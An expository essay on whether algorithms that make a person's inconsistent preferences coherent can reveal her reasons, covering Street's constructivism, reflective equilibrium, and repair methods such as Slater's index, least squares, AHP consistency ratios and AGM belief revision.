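# Computational repair of incoherent preferences and the person's own standpoint

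## What does it mean to correct a person's values by making them coherent?

Computational repair of incoherent preferences uses an algorithm to find contradictions among the things a person says she values, and to change or drop some of them until they are consistent. Such contradictions are common. People prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or accept a general rule but reject what it implies in a particular case, or want an end but see no point in the only means to it. Decision theorists usually treat these contradictions as failures of rational choice. Some philosophers are also interested in them because, on one account of ethics, a person's reasons for acting come from her own evaluative standpoint, which is everything she values or judges to be a reason, taken together. If that account is right, an algorithm that makes someone's attitudes coherent might also identify what she has reason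 to do.

### Three jobs in a circle

The simplest input to such an algorithm is a comparison, in which a person says that one option is better than another and sometimes by how much ("slightly better", "much better"). Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book on what consistent preference requires, opens with an academic choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at the lowest salary, contract B is an associate professorship that pays a little more, and contract C is an assistant professorship that pays a little more again. She ranks A over B because A brings more prestige for only slightly less money, and she ranks B over C for the same reason. But the two small differences in pay add up to one that she minds, so she ranks C over A.

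Each comparison is sensible enough when she makes it, but together they violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Her comparisons form a cycle because they lead back to where they started. Cycles can arise without carelessness. Gustafsson also describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount each time for the sake of health. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

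A cycle is a practical problem because it leaves no best option. An ordinary rule of choice permits a person to take an option only if she prefers no other available option to it, and every contract fails that test for the candidate. She can also be exploited. Suppose she holds contract A. She pays the dean a small bribe to swap it for C, then another to swap C for B, then a third to swap B for A. She now has A again but is three bribes poorer, and the dean can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many conclude from it that cyclic preferences are irrational.

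Gustafsson grants that a candidate who knew the dean's plan could escape the simple pump. She would foresee that once she held B she would pay to get back to A, so she would take C at the first swap and stop there. He therefore gives another pump, in which the fee comes first and the victim knows everything in advance. The dean first offers to let her keep A, and to end the matter, for a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer her B in place of A. If she refuses that too, he will offer her C in place of A. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A minus the fee, and she prefers A minus the fee as long as the fee is small enough. So she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

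This is a strong argument that something in her set of comparisons is wrong, but it gives no reason to single out any one of the three as the mistake.

### Reasons that depend on what a person values

The philosopher Sharon Street denies that there are evaluative facts independent of what we value, so on her view none of these jobs is the best for the person regardless of what that person thinks. "Things are valuable ultimately because we value them, not the other way around," she writes. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, takes this line as the starting point of Street's theory. Street still holds that judgments about reasons can be true or false. According to her paper "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), what makes a fact X a reason for a person A to do Y is that the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about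 reasons". Guardo reproduces the full definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*.

Street's version of this idea is Humean constructivism, the view that a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own evaluative standpoint, and that there are no values every standpoint must contain. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard disagree, holding that certain moral judgments are true from every possible standpoint. Guardo reports that Street accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a perfectly coherent Caligula could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Where people do share reasons, she attributes this to similar starting points and circumstances, and so to "the existence of a shared human nature".

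Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, also rejects a popular description of constructivism as the view that a procedure turns attitudes into moral truths. The usual model is John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people bargain over principles without knowing their own place in society, and whatever they agree on is just. One difficulty with this description, according to the blog post *What is Contructivism in Metaethics?* (2010), a summary of her paper, is that different constructivists propose different procedures, and the procedures themselves cannot settle which one is correct. For Street, a claim about reasons is instead true if it is "entailed from within the practical point of view", which is the standpoint of a creature that takes some things to be better or worse than others. On that understanding, the output of an algorithm run on a person's attitudes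 is true only if those attitudes already entail it.

Street's example is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else and sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street holds that Ann does have a reason to buy one, because it would help her count. That reason depends only on Ann's own aim and a fact about calculators, even if an onlooker would judge her hobby a waste of a life.

Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, try to define "follows" precisely. They represent Ann by a set containing her plans (to count blades of grass) and her beliefs (that she needs a calculator for this, and that she is able to buy one). The plan to buy a calculator follows from the set if, in every possible situation where her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans, she also buys a calculator. This test is clear, but few real choices pass it.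 Someone who wants to reach Amarillo can drive, take the bus, hitchhike or walk, so no single way of going strictly follows, though driving may well be the best. For such cases, Schwartz and Velasco suggest a ranking function, which takes the person's values and the available options and returns the options in order, for instance by how many of her strong values each satisfies. This uses "follows" in a looser sense and requires someone to write the function.

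### How someone can be wrong about her own reasons

Ann's case shows how a person can be mistaken about her reasons even though nothing is valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. Her opinion about calculators is mistaken by the standard of her own aim. Greif distinguishes two kinds of mistake that are possible on Street's view.

A person can be mistaken about their reasons because they have the ordinary facts wrong. Street imagines a simple organism that values only survival and comes upon a plant it doesn't know is poisonous. The organism has a reason not to eat the plant, whether or not it realises this. A second organism that valued only its own death would have a reason to eat it. Neither organism is mistaken in its basic value, because it has no other value to test it against.

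A person can also be wrong by her own lights if one of her judgments conflicts with the rest. The standards for what counts as a conflict must then not bring in values from outside, and Street's solution is to say that they are part of what judging is. Berker's handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) sets out Street's illustration. Imagine someone who thinks, with full attention and all at once, that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that a plane is the only way to get there in time, and that she has no reason at all to board a plane. Street claims that this person has not really made the judgment about Rome, just as someone without children is not a parent. Judging that one must reach an end already involves judging that one has a reason to take the necessary means. A traveller who does not know that only a plane will get her there in time still has a reason to board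 one.

Greif finds only two rules of this sort in Street's account: the one about necessary means, and a rule against thinking that one both has and lacks a reason for the same thing. Transitivity is not among them, so it is unclear whether the job candidate's cyclic preferences conflict with her own standpoint or only with a standard that decision theorists apply to them.

Sometimes two judgments conflict because of a fact the person does not know. In another of Street's cases, which Berker retells, a woman named Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street resolves the conflict in favour of the judgment that is more deeply Beth's, measuring depth by how strongly Beth holds a judgment and how central it is to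 her other judgments. For any ordinary person, that means not eating the chili. Berker and Greif both object that giving priority to deeper judgments is itself an evaluative assumption.

The difference between Ann and Beth is important for any attempt to correct people. Ann keeps all her values and gains a conclusion that her aim and the facts already supported. Beth has to give something up, and a rule about depth determines what. The job candidate also has to give something up to make her preferences transitive, but it is far from clear that any of her three comparisons is deeper than the others. Levy notes in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* that appealing to depth doesn't help when the conflicting judgments are all fairly weak and about equally so.

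### Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

Philosophers had a method for dealing with conflicts among a person's moral views long before anyone proposed using a computer to do it. Reflective equilibrium, which Rawls made famous, is the state a person reaches by adjusting her particular judgments and her general principles to each other until they agree. She may abandon a principle because it has an implication she cannot accept, or she may keep the principle and change her mind about the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

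In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit her initial judgments, and makes only small corrections to those judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as those of human psychology or personal identity, and she may revise any of her initial judgments in response. Rawls thought of the wide version as an ideal, and doubted that anyone could work through every relevant principle and argument.

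The candidate with three contracts might reach different results under the two. Her comparisons fit a principle that many people would find reasonable: take the more senior post unless the difference in pay is large. If she looks only for a principle that matches her judgments, this one will do, and her preferences remain cyclic. If she looks more widely, she will come across transitivity and the money pump, and may decide that she should give up one of her comparisons, or that transitivity is a poor guide to choosing a career.

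The judgments a person starts from also affect where she ends up. Rawls proposed starting from considered judgments, made when people are reasonably informed, calm and without a stake in the answer, and discarding judgments made with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this last filter with the case of someone with far-right commitments who also feels some pull towards equality and liberty, but has little confidence in it. If he discards his hesitant judgments at the outset, he never considers whether a good principle might support those values.

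The person herself does the revising throughout. Arguments and theories can affect the equilibrium only by changing her judgments, so an elegant principle that doesn't persuade her has no effect on it.

### Handing the revision to an algorithm

Someone who accepts Street's view and knows Rawls's method might try to automate the work of making a person's values coherent. She collects the person's comparisons and other value judgments, and chooses one or more axioms as the standard of consistency. Axioms are general rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity, which the person may or may not want to follow. A program searches the stated attitudes for violations of the axioms and changes or drops some attitudes until the set is consistent. A repair rule, which can be a cost function, determines which attitudes change. She then treats the repaired set as the person's corrected values. The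 designer is whoever chooses the consistency standard, the repair rule and its weights.

Humean constructivism offers considerable support for this proposal. Greif stresses that what Street calls scrutiny is not a psychological process a person has to go through. A person's reasons hold whether or not she ever works them out, so there seems to be no objection in principle to somebody else working them out for her. A human standpoint is also too large for anyone to check in full by hand. In Ann's case, the proposal looks harmless. A program with a record of her aim and the relevant fact about calculators could print the conclusion that she has reason to buy one, and it would be odd to complain that the programmer had imposed a value on her.

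The job candidate's case is harder because reversing any one of her three comparisons breaks the cycle. Reversing A over B gives the ranking B, C, A; reversing B over C gives C, A, B; and reversing C over A gives A, B, C. All three repairs satisfy transitivity and change only one answer, but each puts a different job first. A designer could have the program reverse the comparison she made with the least conviction, much as Street gives Beth's deeper judgment priority over her shallower one. Another designer could have it keep her most recent answers, on the theory that she had thought about the offers longest by then. The candidate may never have considered either rule, let alone endorsed one. If the program then reports that, after correction, she prefers the associate professorship, it is unclear whether that result follows from her attitudes or from the designer's repair rule.

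## How do algorithms find and remove contradictions in a person's comparisons?

Reversing any one of the job candidate's three preferences would break her cycle. To choose which one to reverse, an algorithm needs more information, usually the strength of each preference. Suppose she says she prefers A, the full professorship, to B, the associate professorship, by 2 points; B to C, the assistant professorship, by 6; and C to A by 1. Given these numbers, two standard repair methods rank different jobs first.

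### Drawing the answers as arrows

A program usually stores comparisons as a directed graph, in which each option is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the preferred option to the other. A cycle is a path of arrows that leads back to its start. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) point out in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* that someone who compares three options in pairs can give eight different sets of answers. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

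If the person has compared every pair, a program can detect a cycle by counting how many other options each option beats. The answers are consistent exactly when the counts for n options are n − 1, n − 2, and so on down to 0. For three jobs, consistent answers would give counts of 2, 1 and 0, but the candidate's counts are 1, 1 and 1, so the answers contain a cycle.

Counting also reveals how many three-way cycles there are. For each option, let d be the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give a formula that goes back to Kendall and Smith:

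number of three-way cycles = n(n² − 1)/24 − (sum of all d²)/8

Every d is 0 for the candidate, so the formula gives 3 × 8/24 = 1 cycle. If she ranked the jobs consistently, the values of d would be 2, 0 and −2, and the formula would give 1 − 8/8 = 0 cycles.

If a person has compared every pair of options and no three options form a cycle, there are no larger cycles either. When some comparisons are missing, a larger cycle can exist without any three-way cycle. For example, someone might compare six options only in a ring, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and finally the sixth to the first. To check for such cycles, a program can repeatedly remove an option that no remaining option beats. If it removes them all, the order of removal is a consistent ranking. If it gets stuck, every remaining option loses to another remaining option, so there must be a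 cycle among them.

Maas and colleagues also divide the graph into groups in which following the arrows can lead from any option to any other. Every cycle lies inside one of these groups, so a program can repair each group separately and leave the comparisons between groups unchanged.

### Reversing as few answers as possible

A procedure that Slater published in 1961 looks for a ranking that contradicts as few of the person's answers as possible. This minimum number of contradicted answers is Slater's index, and any ranking that achieves it is a nearest adjoining order. Listing all six possible rankings shows that the candidate has a Slater's index of 1 and three nearest adjoining orders.

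| Ranking | Answers it reverses | Number reversed | Total strength reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 | 6 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 2 | 3 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 2 | 7 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 2 | 8 |

Slater's procedure leaves the top three rows tied. The weighted version adds up the strengths of the reversed answers instead of counting them. It reverses C over A, which has a strength of 1, and ranks the jobs A, B, C.

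Graph theorists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem: finding the smallest set of arrows (or the set with the lowest total weight) whose removal leaves no cycles. If the person has compared every pair, reversing those arrows instead of removing them produces a ranking. The same problem comes up in elections, where majorities may prefer candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lampis (2021) explains in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* that Slater's rule considers only who wins each head-to-head contest, while the Kemeny rule weights each contest by the margin of victory.

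The strength of an answer can also be measured by asking the same question several times. Maas and colleagues developed a method that does this for patients with cancer of the larynx, who had to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Patients compared pairs of possible outcomes, one offering a longer life and the other better speech, and went through the comparisons three times. The program first accepts every answer that a patient gave all three times, along with whatever follows from those answers by transitivity. If these stable answers form a cycle, the program stops, and Maas and colleagues recommend looking at the data again rather than forcing a ranking. Otherwise it accepts the strongest unsettled answer, adds whatever follows from it, and repeats. It reverses an answer only if stronger ones already imply the opposite.

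Eight patients finished all three rounds, and five of them had no cycles. One of the other three had cycles that connected twelve outcomes in a single group. The program removed these cycles by reversing four comparisons, which was also Slater's minimum for that patient.

The two methods can produce different rankings. Maas and colleagues imagine someone who compares four options, w, x, y and z, three times. She always ranks x above y and y above z, and always prefers z to w, but she prefers w to x and w to y only two times out of three. Slater's procedure reverses her preference for z over w, even though she never wavered on it, because that one change is enough to produce the ranking w, x, y, z. Maas and colleagues' method keeps that preference and reverses the two on which she wavered, which puts w last instead of first.

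Always giving priority to the firmer answer can also go wrong, as in an example from a referee of the paper with 101 options and eleven rounds of questions. One option loses to 99 of the others by six rounds to five but beats the remaining one, the best of the rest, by seven to four. The program accepts the seven-to-four answer first, which puts this option at the top of the ranking and overturns all 99 narrower answers. Maas and colleagues concede that the result is questionable but expect such cases to be rare. On the candidate's numbers, their rule would accept B over C and then A over B. Together these imply A over C, so the program would drop C over A and rank A first, as weighted reversal does.

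### Searching through the possible rankings

A program can check all six possible rankings of three jobs, but seven options have 5,040 possible rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. niplav (2022), a pseudonymous writer of online notes on making inconsistent preferences consistent, began with a program that checked every ranking and called it "absolutely infeasible" for larger cases.

Computer scientists know of no method that finds a minimum feedback arc set quickly in every case. The problem is one of the 21 that Richard Karp showed to be NP-complete, according to *On the complexity of counting feedback arc sets* (2019), so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Lampis notes that it remains NP-complete even when the person has compared every pair. Checking a finished repair is also difficult. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) contains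 a proof that deciding whether a given ranking reverses the fewest possible answers is coNP-hard, so someone who receives a repaired ranking of many options may have no quick way to confirm that no smaller repair exists. The candidate would probably care most about whether a particular job can come first in some smallest repair. Lampis proves that this question is among the hardest in a class of problems that is probably larger than NP.

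These results concern the worst cases, and exact answers can often be computed for the number of options one person is likely to compare. Dynamic programming, for example, works through sets of options instead of rankings. For each set, the program finds the way of ordering those options at the top of the list that requires the least change to the person's comparisons, using its records for sets with one option fewer. This takes about 2ⁿ steps for n options, according to *Exponential-Time Approximation (Schemes) for Vertex-Ordering Problems* (2025). Twenty options form roughly a million sets. Hecht (2017), in *Exact Localisations of Feedback Sets*, gives another exact method, whose running time depends on how the cycles overlap. It is fast for some graphs with a simple enough pattern of cycles.

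Another approach is integer programming. The program assigns each comparison a variable that is 1 if it gives up that comparison and 0 if it keeps it. For the candidate the problem is to minimise

2x(A over B) + 6x(B over C) + 1x(C over A)

under the condition that the three variables add up to at least 1, so that at least one arrow in the cycle goes. The cheapest solution gives up C over A.

Each cycle requires one such condition, and a large graph can have far too many cycles to list. The solver therefore starts with a few short cycles and finds the optimal solution for those. If another cycle remains, it adds a condition for that cycle and solves again. *Experimental Evaluation of Parameterized Algorithms for Feedback Vertex Set* (2018) describes this technique for the closely related problem of removing options rather than comparisons.

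A program can also find an approximate answer. *Exponential-Time Approximation (Schemes) for Vertex-Ordering Problems* gives a method that takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps and never removes more than twice as many arrows as necessary. The approximation could matter a great deal to the person. If a program guaranteed the candidate a repair of at most twice the minimum total strength, it could return B, C, A, which requires removing arrows with a total strength of 2 instead of 1 and puts a different job first.

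### Splitting the strengths by least squares

Reversal methods either keep an answer or overturn it. The other main method adjusts the strengths, usually all of them at once. It gives each option a score, and chooses the scores so that the differences between them are as close as possible to the strengths the person stated. Let Yᵢⱼ be the strength of the preference for option i over option j, which is negative if the person prefers j. The program chooses scores s that minimise

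the sum, over all compared pairs, of (sᵢ − sⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. This means that for each option i, the differences sᵢ − sⱼ must add up to the same total as the stated strengths Yᵢⱼ. Only differences between scores matter, so the program can also require the scores to add up to zero. If the person has compared every pair, the differences for option i then add up to n × sᵢ, and the solution is

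sᵢ = (sum of Yᵢⱼ over all other options j) / n

So an option's score is the total number of points by which it wins, minus the total by which it loses, divided by the number of options. The candidate's scores are:

- **A** wins by 2 against B and loses by 1 to C, so its score is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.
- **B** loses by 2 to A and wins by 6 against C, so its score is (−2 + 6)/3 = 4/3.
- **C** loses by 6 to B and wins by 1 against A, so its score is (−6 + 1)/3 = −5/3.

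The ranking is B, A, C. It reverses two of her answers, although reversing one would have made them consistent. B comes first because its large win over C raises its score more than its small loss to A lowers it.

The scores account for only part of what she said. Subtracting the differences between scores from the stated strengths leaves a remainder:

| Comparison | Stated strength | Difference between scores | Remainder |
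|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1/3 − 4/3 = −1 | 3 |
| B over C | 6 | 4/3 − (−5/3) = 3 | 3 |
| C over A | 1 | −5/3 − 1/3 = −2 | 3 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 3, which gives no job an overall advantage. If the strengths came from scores, they would add up to zero around any loop. Hers add up to 9, and the method spreads the 9 evenly over the three comparisons because this makes the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. Three changes of 3 give 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, while a single change of 9 to C over A would give 81.

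This split is a simple case of the Hodge decomposition, which mathematicians originally developed for geometry. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the stated strengths, which is 4 + 36 + 1 = 41. The part that fits a ranking accounts for 1 + 9 + 4 = 14 and the cyclic part for the other 27. To repair her preferences, the program keeps the scores and discards the cyclic part, which is about two thirds of the sum of squares.

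Jiang and colleagues would not trust the result. They treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and hold that when it is large there may be no reasonable overall ranking. A program that printed only the candidate's scores would leave out the best evidence that B's first place means little. They add that the ranking can still be reliable on a coarse scale if most of the cycles involve only options that rank close together. For example, a group of gourmets may have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, and still clearly prefer the three delicacies to the three fast foods.

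Least squares is also stricter than transitivity, because it requires the strengths of preferences to add up. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, show that answers can form a consistent ranking and still have a cyclic part. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 10, and A to C by 1. Her answers rank A first, B second and C third, with no cycle. But least squares scores A at 2/3, B at 3 and C at −11/3, so a program meant to remove contradictions would move B ahead of A. She may only have meant that C is terrible compared with B and been careless about how far it falls short of A, or her points may not measure anything that should add up. Singh and Davidov keep the cyclic part and try to identify the cycles that produce it, because they think some preferences may really be cyclic.

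### Missing answers and multiple results

In a later essay on the online forum LessWrong, niplav compares the two approaches on graphs in which some answers may be missing. The reversal method looks for the complete ranking that requires the fewest edits. Each edit adds or removes one arrow, so a reversal counts as two. niplav proves that this is equivalent to finding every minimum feedback arc set, removing it, and then filling in the missing comparisons in every way that creates no new cycle. The method therefore adds preferences the person never stated.

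Many rankings can be equally close to a person's comparisons. If she has said only that she prefers a to b, a third option c can go first, last or in the middle, and all three rankings need the same number of edits. If she has compared nothing, every ranking is equally close. In one example with seven options and seven comparisons, niplav's program found 49 equally close rankings. niplav also checked every possible graph with up to four options, and the average number of closest rankings rose from 1.5 with two options to 2.6 with three and 4.9 with four. These averages weight all graphs equally, including ones with very few arrows, so they don't estimate the number for real people, who may have compared nearly every pair.

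Least squares always produces a single result if ties are acceptable, and its running time grows only with the cube of the number of options. But ties can be uninformative. If the candidate didn't say how strongly she preferred one job to another, and the program counted each comparison as a win by 1, every job would score 0.

A person whose preferences are inconsistent overall may still have consistent preferences within some smaller set, such as among fruits, and it would be natural to want a repair to preserve these. niplav shows that neither method always does so, though on small graphs the reversal method preserves such sets more often on average. No method could always preserve all of them with a manageable number of results. Suppose there are k three-way cycles, stacked so that everything in a higher cycle beats everything in a lower one. Choosing one arrow from each cycle gives a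 consistent set, so there are 3ᵏ such sets. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows in each cycle, so it can preserve at most 2ᵏ of these sets. Preserving them all therefore takes at least 1.5ᵏ rankings, which means at least 58 for ten cycles.

If a person prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, all the closest rankings under the reversal method still put that group on top. niplav conjectures that the same holds for least squares without strengths, and found no exception among graphs with up to five options or in random samples of larger ones.

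### Tables of ratios

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for complex decisions that Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, a person gives ratios instead of points. She might say that safety is three times as important as price. Her answers go into a table, or matrix, where the entry aᵢⱼ is how many times as important item i is as item j, usually on a scale from 1/9 to 9, and the entry for the opposite comparison is 1/aᵢⱼ. The matrix is perfectly consistent if aᵢⱼ × aⱼₖ = aᵢₖ for every three items i, j and k. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so this is the same standard that least squares applies to strengths.

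Hardly anyone meets that standard, so Saaty proposed a measure of how far a matrix falls short. It uses the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, a number that equals n for a perfectly consistent matrix of n items and is larger for any other. The consistency ratio is

CR = ((λ − n)/(n − 1)) / RI

where RI, the random index, is the average value of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for matrices of the same size with random entries. A ratio of 0.1 therefore means that the answers are a tenth as inconsistent as random ones, and Saaty's usual rule is to accept anything up to that.

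*On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz, 2013) uses Saaty's example, in which someone estimates the relative distances of six cities from Philadelphia. The matrix of estimates has a largest eigenvalue of 6.4536, and the random index for six items is 1.24. The consistency ratio is therefore ((6.4536 − 6)/5)/1.24, or about 0.073, which is low enough for the matrix to be accepted.

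The 10% limit is a convention. Saaty later suggested 5% for three items and 8% for four, and Bozóki and colleagues remark that "any rule of acceptance is somehow heuristic". *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) reports that the random index also changes with the number of missing answers. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) proposes a limit for panels of experts, using a different index of inconsistency. This is the highest limit that keeps the expected number of experts who could have passed with random answers below one. A larger panel therefore needs a stricter limit, so whether one expert's answers pass can depend on the size of the panel.

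If a matrix fails, a program can search for the smallest number of entries that would have to change to bring the ratio under the limit. Bozóki and colleagues use an integer program with a 0-or-1 variable for each entry, and test it by planting errors in the Philadelphia matrix. The original entry for Cairo and Chicago is 8, meaning that Cairo is eight times as far away as Chicago. When they replace it with 1/8, the ratio rises to 0.58, and the program correctly identifies that entry as the only one whose correction would be enough. When they change it to 2, the ratio is 0.108, just over the limit, and changing any one of six different entries would bring it back under. Swapping the two entries for Cairo and Tokyo raises the ratio only to 0.081, so the matrix passes and the program does not search for the error.

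The errors in these tests were planted, so the right answer is known, but the program could identify the erroneous entry only when the error was large. Bozóki and colleagues suggest asking the person to reconsider the entries the program has found, rather than correcting them automatically, and starting again if she stands by them.

Other methods make the changes themselves. In *Improving the Ordinal Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, Mikhailov and Siraj begin by noting that a matrix can pass Saaty's test and still contain cycles. Their example has five items, E1 to E5, and its ratio of 0.083 is acceptable under the 10% rule, but it contains four three-way cycles. E3 is in all four because it beats E1 and E2 but loses to E4 and E5, which both lose to E1 and E2.

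Their program reverses one comparison at a time. For each arrow from i to j, it subtracts the number of items i beats from the number j beats. It then reverses the arrow with the largest difference, since that removes the most cycles. In the example, E3 over E1 and E4 over E3 tie, and reversing either would remove two of the four cycles. The program breaks the tie by measuring how far each entry is, on average, from the values that the other entries imply. The average distance is 1.12 for E4 over E3 and 1.06 for E3 over E1, so the program reverses E4 over E3. In the next round it reverses E5 over E3, which removes the remaining cycles and lowers the consistency ratio to 0.055.

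Mikhailov and Siraj describe this solution as equivalent to the optimal one, and it does use the fewest possible reversals. But E3 now beats every other item. If the tie had gone the other way, the program would have reversed E3 over E1 and then E3 over E2, which also takes two reversals but leaves E3 in last place. Whether E3 ranks first or last of the five therefore depends on the difference between 1.06 and 1.12. Saaty's standard method of calculating weights ranks E3 third when applied to the unrepaired matrix.

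### Why gambles are harder to repair

So far every option has been a certain outcome, but most real choices involve risk. The usual standard for preferences over gambles is the set of four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. One is transitivity. Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Continuity requires that if she ranks M between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to her as M. Independence requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when the same third prospect is mixed into both with the same probability. Someone who satisfies all four acts as if she gave each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the gamble with the higher average utility.

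With sure options, only completeness and transitivity can fail, and a graph can show every failure of either kind. Gambles allow contradictions that involve no cycle. The best known is the Allais paradox, which niplav uses as a test case. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. The first preference requires

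u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), and therefore 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5)

while the second requires 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1). No utilities can satisfy both. A graph of these four gambles, however, has just two arrows that don't even touch, so a program that looks for cycles would find nothing to repair.

niplav tried to represent such preferences in a form that an algorithm could work on, and reports that neither of the two attempts in the later essay was satisfactory. One was a graph of the sure outcomes, with a weight on each arrow for the strength of the preference. Least squares can turn such a graph into a utility for each outcome, and the utilities then determine a preference between any two gambles. But the graph can't record many of the contradictions that need repairing. Suppose someone prefers a 75% chance of α (and otherwise β) to a 25% chance of α, but prefers a 30% chance of α to a 70% chance.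 The first preference implies that α is better than β, and the second implies the reverse. A single weight can't express both. Two opposite arrows would show that there is some conflict, but a program could not recover from them which gambles the person had preferred to which.

The other attempt was to list the person's preferences between all possible gambles. Such a list can represent any contradiction. But even two outcomes allow infinitely many gambles, one for each probability, and there is generally no compact way to describe preferences over all of them. niplav found no method for repairing preferences in this form. The notes from 2022 had already described three other structures, including one that treats preferences as a field of small arrows across the space of gambles, but none of them satisfied niplav.

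A short list of gambles is easier to handle. Each stated preference becomes an inequality between utilities, like the two above, and a program can look for utilities that violate as few of these inequalities as possible. No utilities satisfy both Allais preferences, but each preference can be satisfied on its own, so counting violations gives no reason to give up one rather than the other.

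## How much depends on what counts as the smallest change?

Most of the repair algorithms described so far search for a consistent set of preferences that is as close as possible to what the person said. They differ in whether they measure closeness by the number of answers reversed, the total strength of those answers, or squared differences. The usual defence of automatic repair is minimal change, the principle that a repair should alter as little as possible. A designer who follows it can say that the program changes only what consistency requires, without relying on any view about which jobs are good. That defence is weak if several repairs are equally small, or if different measures of "little" favour different repairs.

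### Changing beliefs as little as possible

The principle of minimal change comes from belief revision, the study of how someone should change their beliefs when new information contradicts some of them. The standard theory, published in 1985, is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists minimal change among the field's central ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it as the idea that people should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible.

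Suppose someone believes that a shop opens on Mondays and that today is Monday, so she believes the shop is open. Then she finds it shut. Deleting the belief that it is open is not enough, because her other two beliefs still imply it. In AGM, the largest sets of her old beliefs that don't imply the shop is open are called remainders. Some remainders keep the belief about Mondays, and others keep the belief that today is Monday. A selection function picks the "best" remainders, and she keeps the beliefs they all share. In an equivalent version of the theory, what she keeps depends on a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly their usefulness in inquiry and deliberation. So AGM does not rely only on making the smallest change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule that strictly minimised loss would always keep one whole remainder, and such rules have implausible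 properties.

Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, goes further. He collects declarations of the principle by leading authors in the field, himself included, and argues that their theories never followed it. Part of his case is a short proof that the most obvious way of comparing changes always fails. Suppose someone believes it is not raining, then learns that it is. One possible new set of beliefs includes the belief that the match is off, and another leaves this open. Neither is the smaller change on this comparison, though the second looks like it. The old belief that it was not raining implied that either it was not raining or the match was off. The first set keeps this implied belief, while the second has to give it up, since together with the rain it would imply that the match is off. But the first set adds the belief that it is raining and the match is off, which the second does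 not. Each set therefore departs from the old beliefs somewhere that the other does not. Rott shows that the same holds for any two consistent and logically complete ways of accepting information that contradicts the old beliefs.

Rott's proof depends on either-or beliefs. A list of comparisons between jobs or films contains none, so a program can count how many comparisons each repair changes and prefer the repair that changes the fewest. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff 2011) gives three reasons to keep changes small. Changing preferences takes effort, especially when they come from appetite or addiction. A preference may come from reasoning that the person has forgotten. And stable preferences are part of someone's identity and make long-term plans possible. These are good reasons not to rewrite a person's preferences wholesale, but they do not all apply to the same preferences.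 For example, a craving may be the hardest preference to give up and have no forgotten reasoning behind it.

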